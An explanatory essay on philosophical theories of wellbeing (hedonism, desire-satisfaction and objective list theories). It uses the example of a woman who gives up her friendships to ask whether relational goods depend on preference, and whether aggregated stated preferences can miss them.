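# Human Flourishing, Preferences and the Good of Relationships

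## What is the dispute about?

Wellbeing, in philosophy, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Most accounts of wellbeing allow that friendship, love and family contribute to it, but philosophers disagree about why. Some hold that close relationships are good for people because people want them. Others hold that people want friends because friends are good to have, and that a person who stopped wanting them would still lose something by going without. The disagreement matters outside philosophy too, because economists and public bodies often judge what is good for people by recording what they prefer and adding up the results.

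Suppose that Ruth tells her friends she prefers to spend her evenings alone. She turns down dinners and leaves messages unanswered. Over six or seven years her friends stop inviting her, and the friendships lapse without a quarrel. Ruth reads, cooks and sleeps well, and if anyone asks, she says she likes it this way. Many people will suspect that her life has gone worse than it might have. If they are right, the reason may be that her evenings are duller than the dinners would have been, or that she wants something she does not admit to wanting. Or it may be that friendship is simply good for a person, and Ruth now has less of it.

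### Good for Ruth

The suspicion is about what is good *for Ruth*, which is easily confused with other kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the words "good for" to mark the difference. The serenity of a Vermeer is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive the money, but it may or may not be good for the giver. Similarly, Ruth's friends may feel that she let them down, which is a moral complaint, and a novelist may see an austere beauty in her solitude, but neither judgment is about how her life has gone for her.

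The dispute is about whether a friendship benefits a person in itself, apart from anything it leads to. Money is the standard example of something good only for what it leads to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) explains. Everyone in the dispute accepts that friendship also leads to good things, such as a lift to hospital or news of a job.

Some writers prefer to speak of flourishing, meaning wellbeing understood as living and functioning well across a whole life. According to the entry on wellbeing, the word may bias the analysis towards natural teleology, the idea that living things have purposes built into their nature. But one can ask whether Ruth is flourishing without assuming that human beings have such a purpose.

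### What Ruth prefers

Ruth has told everyone what she prefers, but this may not settle the matter. A preference is only a comparative attitude that ranks one option above another, and there are several ways to find out what a person prefers.

Ruth's stated preference is what she tells her friends or would tell a survey. Her revealed preference is what an observer would infer from her choices alone, such as staying at home when she is invited out. Economists had practical reasons to favor inferring preferences from choices. Pleasure and pain are hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices yield a ranking, and money gives the ranking a scale. Cost-benefit analysis, for example, as Hausman and McPherson (2009) describe it in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, measures welfare by the satisfaction of preferences and infers those preferences from people's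 willingness to pay. But choices are ambiguous. Ruth's staying at home is equally consistent with a taste for solitude and with a belief that her friends invited her out of politeness.

If she does believe that, and the belief is false, her preference rests on a mistake. Her informed preference is what she would want with full relevant information and clear reasoning. Philosophers disagree about how much information is enough. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) distinguishes between the preferences people can form with accurate information and careful judgement and the "ideal" preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. Both standards also require some consistency, so that someone who ranks dinner above a film and a film above a book, for instance, should rank dinner above the book. Fumagalli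 defends the first standard and thinks the second is untenable. Under the first, Ruth's informed preference is what she would want if she knew that her friends missed her. Under the second, it is what she would want if she could foresee every evening of both lives, and critics doubt that the preferences of someone so changed would show what is good for Ruth as she is.

Preferences can also be about more than a person's own good, so even a sincere and well-informed ranking may not show what she thinks is best for her. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (Hausman 2023) argues that preferences in economics are total evaluations, which rank options by everything the person thinks relevant, including her own good. Suppose Ruth stayed in because she had promised to finish a dead colleague's translation. She preferred to stay in, all things considered, but if someone had asked which evenings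 would be better for *her*, she might have said the dinners.

In relationships, it is hard to separate preferences about one's own life from other preferences. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease, strongly wanting him to recover, and never learning that he did. The recovery fulfils the desire, but it is hard to believe that it makes the well-wisher's own life go better. Parfit therefore considers a narrower theory, the Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. He tests it on an exile who can never find out what becomes of his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, the exile's desire that his children do well is unfulfilled, but on the Success Theory this is not bad for him. If their lives go wrong partly because of how he raised them, it is bad for him, because he wanted to be a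 successful parent and was not. Much of what people want for those they love falls close to this line. Ruth's wish that her old friends be happy is not about her own life, but a wish to have been a good friend to them would be.

### Three families of theory

Parfit also gave the subject its usual division into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

Hedonism holds that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the classical utilitarian, measured pleasure and pain by their duration and intensity. On this view, Ruth's life has gone worse if the dinners would have left her with a better balance. She is not the final authority on that, since people misjudge what they would enjoy. Hedonism is closer to the next family of theories than it looks. Parfit doubts that quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy share any common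 feeling. He suggests they are alike in that people want these experiences while having them. A hedonist who agrees will say that if someone knows what both evenings would be like and prefers reading *King Lear* at home to a party with friends, he has a better evening reading, even if it is odd to call what he gets from it "more pleasure".

Desire theories hold that things are good for a person because they satisfy her desires or preferences. A preference is satisfied when what she prefers comes about, whether or not she ever learns of it. If Ruth wants her friends' affection and has lost it without noticing, she is worse off. Even if she wants only solitude, a desire theory can still hold that her life lacks something. Parfit points out that a person might be glad of whichever of two evenings he chose. If being glad afterwards proved the choice right, each evening would be better than the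 other, a contradiction. So the theory has to compare how strongly he would prefer each evening if he had it. By the same reasoning, Ruth may be content with her life and still have missed one that she would have wanted more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if a better-informed Ruth would want friends but the actual Ruth does not, giving her friends now satisfies no desire she has, and that a theory that still calls this a benefit is really a list theory that uses desires to find out what is on the list.

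Objective list theories hold that several things are good for a person whether or not she desires or enjoys them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, the development of one's abilities, and having children and being a good parent. His examples of bad things include betrayal and deception. In *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, Fletcher (2013) proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. If friendship belongs on the list, Ruth has lost something that was good for her. This does not show that her life has gone worse overall, because Fletcher leaves open how much each item counts, and what Ruth gained in achievement may have made up for the loss.

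Perfectionism is a close relative of the list theories. It holds that what is good for a person is what develops or exercises human nature well, so friendship would be good for us if living with others is part of that nature. Hybrid theories, one of which Parfit sketches at the end of his discussion, hold that a person benefits only when she wants or enjoys something that is also independently worthwhile. On such a view, Ruth would get little or no benefit from a friendship she neither wanted nor enjoyed, or from a solitary pastime that she loved but that had no worth of its own.

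### Naming a good and explaining it

The three families partly answer different questions. Woodard (2012), in *Classifying theories of welfare*, objects that the usual division hides a distinction he takes from the philosopher Roger Crisp. Asking which things are good for people yields a list, while asking why they are good yields a good-maker, the property that explains why something benefits a person. Fletcher compares the Ten Commandments with the divine command theory of ethics. These don't compete, because the commandments list wrong acts, while the theory holds that acts are wrong because God forbids them.

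A desire theorist and a list theorist can both list friendship as a good and still disagree about why it is good. For the desire theorist, friendship is good for Ruth because she wants it, or would want it under the right conditions. Fletcher quotes David Sobel's formula that the relevant desire "grounds, not merely tracks" what is good for her. The list theorist denies this. She may explain the good of friendship by something else, such as the fulfilment of human nature, or she may say that it has no further explanation. Parfit draws the same contrast for deception: on the Success Theory, being deceived is bad for people because they do not want it, and on the list theory, people do not want it because it is bad for them. Since nearly everyone wants friends, the two theorists will agree that friendship is good for nearly everyone, but they will disagree about whether it is good for someone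 who has really stopped wanting friends.

A list theorist can still take Ruth's attitudes into account. Friendship consists partly of affection, as Fletcher notes, so if Ruth felt none, she would have no friendship to benefit from, and dragging her to dinner would not create one. But on the list theory, her friendships can be good for her without a further preference for having friends. She might be fond of her friends, wish she were the sort of person who needed nobody, and still be better off for the friendships.

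The questions of what is good for a person and why it is good are independent enough to allow some odd pairings of answers. Woodard describes a theory that combines a desire theorist's list, which includes whatever a person desires, with a different kind of explanation. On this theory, getting these things is good because it fulfils her nature as an autonomous agent, which has objective value. He also leaves room for the view that no general explanation exists. We therefore learn rather little about why someone thinks certain things are good by finding out which things she would list.

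### Two claims

Friendship is an example of a relational good, one that exists only between people. The dispute involves two claims about such goods. The first is that relational wellbeing is a real good which preference does not create. The second is that adding up stated preferences can miss it. The first claim is about what makes something good and the second is about how to measure it, but arguments for one are often mistaken for arguments for the other.

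Adding up what is good for each person is different from aggregating their preferences. Some philosophers think that what is good overall is just the sum of what is good for each person, a view that John Rawls attributed to utilitarians. Preference aggregation combines many people's preferences into one ranking or score. Someone could accept the philosophers' view but distrust preference aggregation because she doubts that what people say they prefer matches what is good for them.

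Suppose the first claim is true, and friendship is good for people whatever they prefer. If people also know this, report it honestly when asked, and care about friendship in proportion to what it does for them, then their combined answers will indicate where the good lies, although the answers do nothing to make it good. (The second claim is interesting only if it means that actual people are liable to err when answering actual questions, not just that they conceivably could.) Hausman and McPherson defend welfare economics on roughly these lines. They deny that welfare *is* the satisfaction of preferences, but argue that preferences are reliable indicators of it where people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. *Preferences in Welfare Economics* (Hausman 2012) likewise treats preference satisfaction as evidence of wellbeing and not as what wellbeing consists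 in. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Sarch 2015) replies that this strategy does not yet fully solve the problem. The reply seems fair as far as it goes, since whether people meet Hausman and McPherson's conditions when the question is friendship is a factual matter that has to be investigated.

Suppose instead that the first claim is false and a desire theory is correct, so that friendship is good for Ruth only because she wants it. A survey could still miss this good. Parfit distinguishes local preferences, about particular moments, from global ones, about a whole life or a large part of it, and finds theories that appeal to global preferences more plausible. Ruth might prefer to be alone on any given evening, while also preferring that her life as a whole have friends in it. A planner who added up her answers for each evening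 would record a strong demand for solitude and miss that friendship was good for her, even by the desire theory's standard. The planner would make the same mistake if Ruth had said she preferred solitude in order to sound self-sufficient, or because she wrongly believed that nobody missed her.

So if a survey is wrong about friendship, that alone is not evidence against desire theories, and a successful argument against them would not show that any particular survey was wrong.

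## Why think that a good life is one in which people get what they want?

If a desire theory is right, friendship is good for Ruth because she wants it, and most desire theorists add that the stronger the desire, the greater the benefit. Heathwood thinks, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, that we should not expect many direct arguments for such a theory, since it may be among the most basic claims about value. But there are considerations in its favor, some of which are hard to dismiss.

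### Four arguments

Suppose that Ruth's old friends start visiting again and the visits leave her cold. She is not too proud to admit that she likes them, and nothing she could learn would warm her to them. It is hard to see what good the visits do her in themselves. The philosopher Peter Railton thought that an account of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if that good could leave him quite unmoved, even when he was rational and aware. This suggests an argument:

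- Nothing is good in itself for a person unless she finds it attractive, or would if she were rational and aware.
- Wanting something is the clearest case of finding it attractive.
- So what is good for a person depends on what she wants or would want.

Philosophers call the first premise the resonance constraint, and Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, considers it the most important motivation for desire theories. But the argument's conclusion is weaker than a desire theory. The conclusion is only that people must want something to benefit from it, whereas desire theorists also believe that wanting it is enough and explains the benefit. Hybrid theorists can accept the whole argument, because they think that people benefit from friendship only if they also want or enjoy it.

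Desires are also easier to fit into a scientific picture of the world than objective goods seem to be. If friendship were good for Ruth regardless of how anyone felt about it, its goodness would seem to be a fact beyond those about her psychology and circumstances, and it is hard to say what sort of fact that would be. Ruth's wanting something, however, is an ordinary psychological fact. So if we hope to explain wellbeing without adding anything mysterious to the world, we should explain it by desires. The boldest such explanation is that being good for Ruth just *is* being desired by Ruth. But a hedonist can use the same argument, because feeling pleasure is an ordinary psychological fact too. A perfectionist may also be able to use it, if biologists and psychologists can study human nature.

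A related argument is that people have reason to do only what satisfies their desires, and everyone has some reason to do what is good for them, so what is good for them must satisfy their desires. List theorists will reject the first premise because they think Ruth has a reason to keep her friends whether or not she wants them.

A desire theory can also explain very different benefits in the same way:

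- Friendship, knowledge and a good dinner all benefit people, though they have little else in common.
- The people who benefit from them nearly always want them.
- One explanation that covers every case is better than a separate explanation for each.
- So, unless we find cases that it cannot cover, we should conclude that these things benefit people because people want them.

Heathwood argues that pleasure is not an exception, though it might look like one. A pleasant experience may simply be one that the person wants to be having, in which case a desire theory already covers it. Or pleasure may be a distinctive kind of feeling, to which someone could be indifferent. If she were, it is not clear that it would do her any good.

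The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Aristotle, objects that people want things like writing a great novel because they think those things are good, rather than thinking them good because they want them. If so, we would expect nearly everyone to want friends whether or not a desire theory is true, and the fact that they do would be no evidence for one. A desire theorist can reply that Ruth's reason for wanting a friend need not be what makes the friend good for her. But then the argument has to rest on the rare people who do not want the supposed good, and Heathwood claims only that it may be at least as plausible to deny that friendship benefits such people as to insist that it does.

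The remaining argument is about respect. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi defended a principle of "preference autonomy", which says that the ultimate criterion of what is good for someone can only be his own wants and preferences. The reasoning is roughly that people are entitled to judge their own lives, so Ruth's preferences should settle whether friendship is good for her. If it were good for her whatever she preferred, the argument goes, someone else's judgement would have overruled hers.

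The weak point is the step about overruling. One can think that Ruth is mistaken about her own good and still think that nobody may interfere with her, because a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Harsanyi himself excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice when adding up preferences for a whole society, though Heathwood finds it unclear whether he also thought that satisfying such preferences does the individual no good.

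### The experience machine

Desire theories also gained support from an objection to hedonism. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them whatever experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. Someone on the machine might believe she was writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. She would not know she was plugged in, and the machine would never break down. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a mistake.

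If plugging in would be bad for the person who did it, that is a serious problem for hedonism. The machine can supply as much pleasure as any real life and more than most, so a hedonist apparently has to say that life on the machine would be at least as good. A desire theorist can say that people on the machine would lack things they want. People who want to write a novel usually want more than the experience of writing one, and on the machine there is no novel. Similarly, Ruth could seem to spend every evening at dinner with people who adored her, but if she wants friends, she wouldn't have any, because nobody would be there.

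The experience machine moved people from hedonism towards desire theories because these theories still make what is good for a person depend on her own attitudes, but allow it to depend on what happens outside her head too. This movement had begun before the machine appeared, since G. H. von Wright, Brian Barry, Richard Brandt and John Rawls had all endorsed preference-based accounts by 1971. The machine also doesn't favor desire theories over list theories, because a list theorist can equally object that the person on the machine has no friends. And a desire theorist has to admit that the machine might be ideal for someone who wanted only the experiences.

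The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the following reply as the hedonists' strongest. People tend to get more pleasure by pursuing other things than by pursuing pleasure itself. So even if hedonism were true, we would probably be better off believing that novels and friendships matter in their own right, and people who believed that would recoil from the machine. Our recoiling is therefore weaker evidence against hedonism than it looks. Most philosophers do seem to recoil. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, included the machine in the *Survey questions* it put to academic philosophers in 2020. Of those who answered, 76.9% would not enter and 13.3% would. But the question was only whether they would enter, and someone might refuse because her children need her, without thinking that the machine would be worse for *her*.

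### From pleasure to choice

Economists had been moving away from pleasure for longer, and for a more practical reason. A. C. Pigou, an early welfare economist, agreed with the classical utilitarians that welfare consists of states of consciousness. But he needed something he could measure, so in 1920 he proposed to relate these states to money. He saw that the relation was indirect. What someone will pay for a concert ticket shows how much she wants to go. It indicates how much satisfaction she will get only if people want things roughly in proportion to the satisfaction they bring. Pigou therefore treated desire as evidence of wellbeing, not as what wellbeing consists in.

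Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and kept the desires. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, made this easier. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, who helped to found it, stipulated that for the purposes of his essay "good" would mean whatever a person desires. By 1971, D. M. Winch's textbook *Analytical Welfare Economics* used a similar definition as an account of being better off. Winch defined utility as whatever an individual tries to maximize, inferred that people choose more of it over less, and concluded that we can treat "more utility" as synonymous with "better off". On that definition, Ruth can hardly choose an evening that is worse for her, because an evening counts as better for her if she chooses it.

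Equating welfare with getting what one wants is convenient for economists because it makes welfare easier to measure, but Heathwood notes that ease of measurement is no evidence that a theory of welfare is true. Harsanyi's principle at least gives a reason to defer to preferences that does not depend on what economists can measure.

### Present desires, lifetime totals and whole lives

The simplest version of this view is that a person is better off to the extent that her present desires are satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a boy whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub. He is so angry that he holds a gun to his head and wants, at that moment, to pull the trigger. Doing so would satisfy his present desire but would not make his life go as well as possible.

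A *summative* theory considers the rest of his life. It adds up all the satisfactions, giving more weight to stronger desires, and subtracts the frustrations. On this theory, the boy should put the gun down because he would otherwise lose decades of satisfied desires. But one can raise the total by creating desires just to satisfy them. Parfit imagines offering someone a free, unlimited supply of an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for another dose every morning. Each satisfied desire would raise the person's total, but it is hard to believe that the drug would make their life better.

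On a *global* theory, wellbeing depends instead on what people want for their lives as a whole. On one version, the best life for someone is the life she most wants to lead, even if another would contain a larger total of satisfied desires. Most people would rather not be addicts, so on this view the drug does not benefit them. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant (2025) argues that social scientists also have a global theory in mind, perhaps without realizing it, when they equate wellbeing with life satisfaction. He adds that only such a theory lets individuals decide what makes their own lives go well. If he is right, Harsanyi's appeal to people's own judgement supports global theories but gives little support to summative ones, on which the total of someone's satisfied desires can override her own view of her life.

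Global theories have trouble elsewhere. Heathwood imagines a man who diverts a runaway trolley away from five strangers and onto himself. He gets the outcome he most prefers, but it is surely not the best outcome for him. A summative theory explains this easily, since the dead satisfy few desires, whereas a global theory seems to imply that he acted in his own interest. (People can also form preferences about their lives in ignorance of the alternatives, which is one reason why many theorists turn to informed preferences.)

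### Being moved and being attracted

Heathwood proposes counting people's actual desires, including those about particular moments and about other people, but being more careful about what a desire is. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who describes sitting indoors after a morning's work and longing for a walk. A note arrives from an acquaintance in a deep depression, and Gosling goes to see him with a sinking heart. Gosling must have wanted to go in one sense, since he was free to take the walk instead, but in another sense he did not want to go at all.

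In the behavioral sense, to want something is to be disposed to try to get it. In this sense, people want to do whatever they do voluntarily, and they want one thing more than another if they would choose it over the other. In the other sense, which Heathwood calls genuine attraction, to want something is to find it appealing, be at least a little enthusiastic about it, and tend to view it with pleasure. People can voluntarily do things that don't appeal to them, as Gosling did. On Heathwood's theory, only satisfying desires in the genuine-attraction sense makes a person's life go better.

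Heathwood defends the theory by showing that it handles cases where simpler ones go wrong. Suppose you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza, and you say you are full so that your friend will take it. You never regret it, so you got what you most preferred, and a theory based on behavioral desires implies that you did what was best for yourself. It seems truer to say that you made a small sacrifice, and Heathwood can say this because eating the slice was what appealed to you. A man who is giving up smoking may have a miserable month even though he most wants not to smoke throughout it. A museum visitor who hears how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur may form a very strong preference not to be, judging by what she would pay to avoid it. Satisfying that preference does her no good, because the danger is too remote to bother her.

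If the drug doesn't appeal to Parfit's addict and he takes it only because he is compelled to, the injections do him no good. If he looks forward to them, Heathwood accepts that they benefit him. Because the drug has no side effects and costs nothing, Heathwood thinks the case is closer to introducing someone to a new hobby than to addiction in the medical sense. Some readers will think this concedes too much.

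The theory counts more of our desires for our friends than Parfit's Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. If you would really love to see your friend enjoy the pizza, and would feel guilty eating it yourself, then giving it away may be the best thing for you. Getting what you want for other people benefits you, provided that you care wholeheartedly and not out of a grudging sense of duty. Heathwood therefore needs another way to handle Parfit's stranger, whose recovery seems to do the well-wisher no good if he never learns of it, and he offers one elsewhere.

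One might object that the theory leaves too much out. Heathwood considers a being that pursues goals even though nothing appeals to it. If it sets out to win a game of chess and wins, it can seem obvious that it is better off than if it had lost. Heathwood thinks this is because we picture someone like Spock from *Star Trek*, who does have feelings. A being that truly did not mind losing would be like IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, and he concludes that winning would not benefit it. If he is right, choosing and achieving goals is not enough for wellbeing without some feeling for what one achieves.

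This brings the theory close to hedonism. Heathwood believes that being attracted to something while believing that it is happening is the same as taking pleasure in it. But unlike hedonism, the theory requires the thing to actually happen, so a desire for friends is still unsatisfied on the experience machine.

Railton's claim that a person's good must engage him is about attraction, so it does not obviously support counting mere dispositions to choose as desires. Economists observe choices, and people often choose what does not attract them. Ruth habitually turns down dinners, so in the behavioral sense she wants to stay at home. But she may long for company and stay at home out of shyness, in which case Heathwood's theory implies that company would be good for her. The strongest argument for desire theories therefore supports a version on which economists cannot simply infer what is good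 for people from their choices.

### How many philosophers agree?

Desire theories have a reputation as the leading view of wellbeing. Heathwood quotes Daniel Haybron, who in 2008 called the desire theory the dominant account among economists and philosophers over roughly the last century. He also quotes William Shaw, who in 1999 thought it was probably dominant among social scientists as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to its "current dominance". *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* describes only a weaker idea as popular, namely that desire satisfaction explains differences in wellbeing "at least partly", which leaves room for other goods.

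The 2020 survey gives a different impression, at least of philosophers. Of those who answered the question on wellbeing, 53.2% accepted or leaned towards an objective list theory, 18.6% desire satisfaction, and 12.7% "hedonism/experientialism", while 20.1% gave some other answer. (The figures add up to more than 100% because people could endorse several options. Counting only those who endorsed a single option, the first three become 49.9%, 15.1% and 10.1%.)

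The options were labels without definitions. In a planning document, PhilPapers (2020) had offered "hedonism", and the later wording presumably includes people who think that only experiences matter, but that they matter for more than pleasure. "Desire satisfaction" did not distinguish actual from informed desires, or totals from global preferences. Perfectionism and hybrid theories had no separate options, although thirteen respondents wrote in a hybrid view. Some people who chose the objective list may have meant only that friendship and knowledge belong on a list of goods, without a settled opinion about why.

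The sample has limits too. PhilPapers invited 7,685 philosophers, nearly all of them at departments in English-speaking countries or publishing in English, and 1,785 completed the survey. The wellbeing question went to a random sixth of them and was optional for the rest, so a little under a thousand answered it. PhilPapers did not ask it in the previous survey, in 2009, so the results can't show a trend. Still, the objective list would be well ahead even if everyone who gave some other answer were counted as a desire theorist. Haybron and Shaw may have been right about philosophers when they wrote, and may still be right about economists, whom PhilPapers did not survey.

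## When does getting what one wants fail to benefit a person?

Critics of desire theories usually argue by counterexample, describing someone who gets what he wants and seems no better off, or even worse off. There are many such cases, and *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell 2023) is a doctoral thesis about objections to these theories. But a case that refutes one version of the theory often doesn't refute another, so it helps to specify which version is being discussed.

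Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out one of the simplest, a summative theory that counts only what a person wants for its own sake. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths of her satisfied desires, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths of her frustrated ones, then

wellbeing = (s₁ + s₂ + …) − (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The theory counts a person's actual desires, even ill-informed ones. It also requires her to want the thing while she has it, so fame does not benefit her if it comes after she has stopped wanting it.

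The words "for its own sake" exclude things that people want only as a means. If a skier wants snow only because she has booked a trip, and then has to cancel it, the snow does not benefit her. Heathwood has doubts even about this restriction. A father who longs to see As on his son's report card seems to benefit when he sees them, though he may want the grades only for what they lead to.

### Desires that backfire

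The boy who holds a gun to his head over a nightclub is a problem for the theory that only present desires count. A defender could reply that the theory only covers how well off he is at that moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this reply unsatisfactory too, because from any perspective he would be better off putting the gun down.

A summative theory avoids the problem by counting his later desires, and Heathwood uses the same idea to answer a large family of counterexamples. Suppose a thirsty man wants to drink from a river that he does not know is polluted. Critics say that drinking would be bad for him even though he wants to. Heathwood replies that it would be good in itself but bad all things considered. If the desire to drink has a strength of, say, 5, and the illness would frustrate later desires with a combined strength of 40, then drinking contributes 5 − 40 = −35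 to his wellbeing, while going thirsty contributes only −5. So the theory implies that he should not drink, and it does so without assuming anything about what he would want if he knew more.

Heathwood answers the objection that quenching the thirst is not good for the man even in itself by comparing the two lives only up to a few minutes after the drink, before the illness begins. Up to that point, the man who drank seems better off. The same test works for people who know the facts but are weak-willed. Someone who dreads the dentist would normally be worse off for staying away, but if he were going to die that afternoon whatever he did, he would be better off spending the time on something he liked.

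Advertising raises a slightly different worry, because it can make people want things they would never have wanted otherwise, such as a new gadget. Often they stop wanting the gadget soon after they get it, and then the theory implies that it doesn't benefit them. If they remain glad to have it and can afford it, Heathwood thinks it does benefit them, and that an objectionable process can produce a perfectly good desire. This seems right about gadgets, but it is harder to accept when a person's desires were shaped by a lifetime of being told not to expect much.

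### Compulsions

Parfit's addictive drug example is an objection to summative theories. Warren Quinn described a purer case, which Heathwood also discusses. A man is in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off. If his state consists only of this disposition, it is hard to see how turning on radios would benefit him.

One reply is to count only desires that a person wants to have. Most addicts wish they were rid of their craving, so satisfying it would not benefit them. But many people never think about their desires, and animals presumably can't. Heathwood points out that this reply seems to imply that nothing can benefit them. Parfit's solution, a global theory, has a similar problem with people who have no desires about their lives as a whole.

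It is also unclear why a desire about one's whole life should always take priority over a more particular desire that conflicts with it. Ruth might firmly see herself as someone who needs nobody, yet warm to every friend who visits. It would be odd to conclude that the visits do her no good because they don't fit her view of herself.

Heathwood himself replies that only genuine attraction counts, which covers both the radio man and an addict who does not find the drug appealing. He cites the psychologist Kent Berridge, who argues that "wanting" can occur without "liking" and that this helps explain addiction. Heathwood's reply is probably the desire theorist's best answer to compulsion, since it identifies what is missing in these cases and does not exclude people who never reflect.

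### The stranger who recovers

In Parfit's example, someone wants a stranger to recover from an illness, and the stranger does, but the well-wisher never hears of it. The recovery does not seem to benefit the well-wisher. This is a problem for any theory that says fulfilling a person's desire benefits them, whatever the desire is about and whether or not they find out. Desires about what happens after one's death raise the same difficulty.

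One response is to restrict what the desires may be about. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, counts only desires for things that could not happen at a given time unless the person existed then. The stranger can recover whether or not the well-wisher exists, so his recovery does not count. But this test divides people's concern for their friends in an odd way. Ruth's desire to be friends with Ann passes, because their friendship could not exist without Ruth, but her desire that Ann get over an illness fails. On Overvold's view, Ann's recovery can benefit Ruth only through its effects on Ruth, for instance by making her happy.

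Heathwood objects that the restriction excludes too much. Some people want their team to win as strongly as they want anything for themselves, and it is hard to deny that a victory is good for them. The same goes for devoted parents whose children do well.

His alternative is to require that the person be aware of getting what she wants. The well-wisher gets nothing from a recovery he never hears about, but it seems more plausible that he benefits if someone tells him about it. This requirement also allows sports fans and parents to benefit from what happens to others. However, it implies that a woman isn't harmed by her husband's affair if she never discovers it and it never affects anything else she cares about. Many people think the affair does harm her.

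On this theory, she is still worse off than she would be in the marriage she thinks she is in. She wants a faithful husband, and if she had one and knew it, her desire would be satisfied. She only believes that she has one, so she misses that benefit. But the theory also implies that the betrayal is not bad for her in itself, and people who think it is will have to give up either the awareness requirement or the desire theory. Some philosophers keep the simple theory and accept that the stranger's recovery benefits the well-wisher. In 2005, Heathwood defended the simple theory against every kind of defective desire, but added that it was probably false anyway because of cases like the stranger.

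### Self-sacrifice

Overvold designed his restriction to solve another problem. He imagined a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. The father has little money but a huge life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons finish college and have happy lives. The father has clearly sacrificed himself, but a theory that identifies his good with what he most wants, all things considered, implies that he did what was best for himself.

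The objection is meant to cover every case of self-sacrifice:

- A sacrifice has to be voluntary, so the person does what she most wants to do.
- She has to know what she is giving up, so her preference is an informed one.
- She has to end up worse off than she could have been.
- If whatever she most wants with full information is best for her, she cannot meet all three conditions.

More information would not solve this problem, because the father already has it. The economist Amartya Sen had similarly criticized the theory in 1977 for "definitional egoism". Brandt, who had defended a desire theory of this kind, accepted Overvold's criticism.

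*Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) argues that this case, like that of the man who diverts the trolley onto himself, is a problem for global theories but not for summative ones. If the father had lived, he would have felt guilty at times, but he would have had decades of satisfied desires. The life he chose contains far fewer, so he gave up the better life. A summative theory therefore implies that he made a sacrifice, without excluding any of his desires for his sons. This seems to answer Overvold, though total desire satisfaction then overrides the father's own fully informed preference.

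A person can also want to be badly off. Heathwood describes a man who feels guilty about past crimes and punishes himself with a tedious, exhausting job. On the simple theory, the job can be bad for him even though he wanted it, if it frustrates enough of his other desires. But if someone's *only* desire is to be badly off, the theory seems to yield a contradiction. If she is badly off, her only desire is satisfied, so she is not badly off. If she is not badly off, her only desire is frustrated, so she is badly off. Few people, if any, are like this, but a theory of wellbeing should not yield a contradiction even about an imaginary person.

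### Having known nothing else

Global theories can handle the case of the addictive drug but have trouble with the case of the orphan monk, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A young man began training as a monk in early childhood. He can now stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of the other two lives, so he chooses to stay. His preference is sincere and concerns his whole life, but he might still have been better off leaving.

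The usual response is to ask what he would choose if he knew what cooking and gardening were like. A summative theory does not need this step. Heathwood gives the example of a cyclist who does not know it is about to rain. She most wants to go out, but once soaked she would strongly want to be indoors, so staying at home would give her the better balance of satisfaction over frustration. Similarly, if the monk would have wanted and got more as a gardener, gardening would have been better for him, whatever he prefers now.

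People also lose desires because they cannot satisfy them. The philosopher Jon Elster called this sour grapes, after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides he does not want them. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried about a more serious version, in which people who live for years in poverty or subordination come to want little more than they have. Suppose Ruth had always wanted friends, but moved to a town where nobody would befriend her, and after ten lonely years she stopped wanting them. If a theory bases her well-being only on whether she has what she now wants, it implies that having no friends is not bad for her.

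This objection is harder to answer than the monk's case because Ruth need not be ignorant of what she is missing. She may remember exactly what it was like to have friends. A global theory doesn't help if she has also adjusted her hopes for her life as a whole.

The best reply is to compare Ruth's life with the one she would have had in a friendlier town. A summative theory counts the balance of satisfaction over frustration, not the proportion of her desires that she satisfies. Suppose her remaining desires have a total strength of 10 and she satisfies them all, for a balance of 10. In the friendlier town she would have wanted more. She would have satisfied desires with a total strength of 60 and failed to satisfy others with a total strength of 20, for a balance of 40. The theory then implies that the unfriendly town has been bad for her, even though she now has everything she wants.

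Heathwood similarly says that someone with undemanding tastes, who likes only Muzak and mashed potatoes, may get bored with them or never want them very intensely, and so may be worse off than someone who has learned to love Mozart. But he adds that someone who will never be able to afford concerts is probably better off without the taste for them. Likewise, if Ruth really cannot have friends, it may be good for her to stop pining for them but still bad for her that she had to.

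The hard case is a person whose desires have adapted to her circumstances and who is just as satisfied as she would have been in a life that needed no adapting. Heathwood would say that her life is then just as good for her. This is easy to believe about someone who has come to like the background music in a dentist's waiting room, but harder to believe about a wife who has learned to be content with a husband who despises her. A desire theorist can say that few such people are as content as they claim. That may be true, but it leaves open how good life is for those who are.

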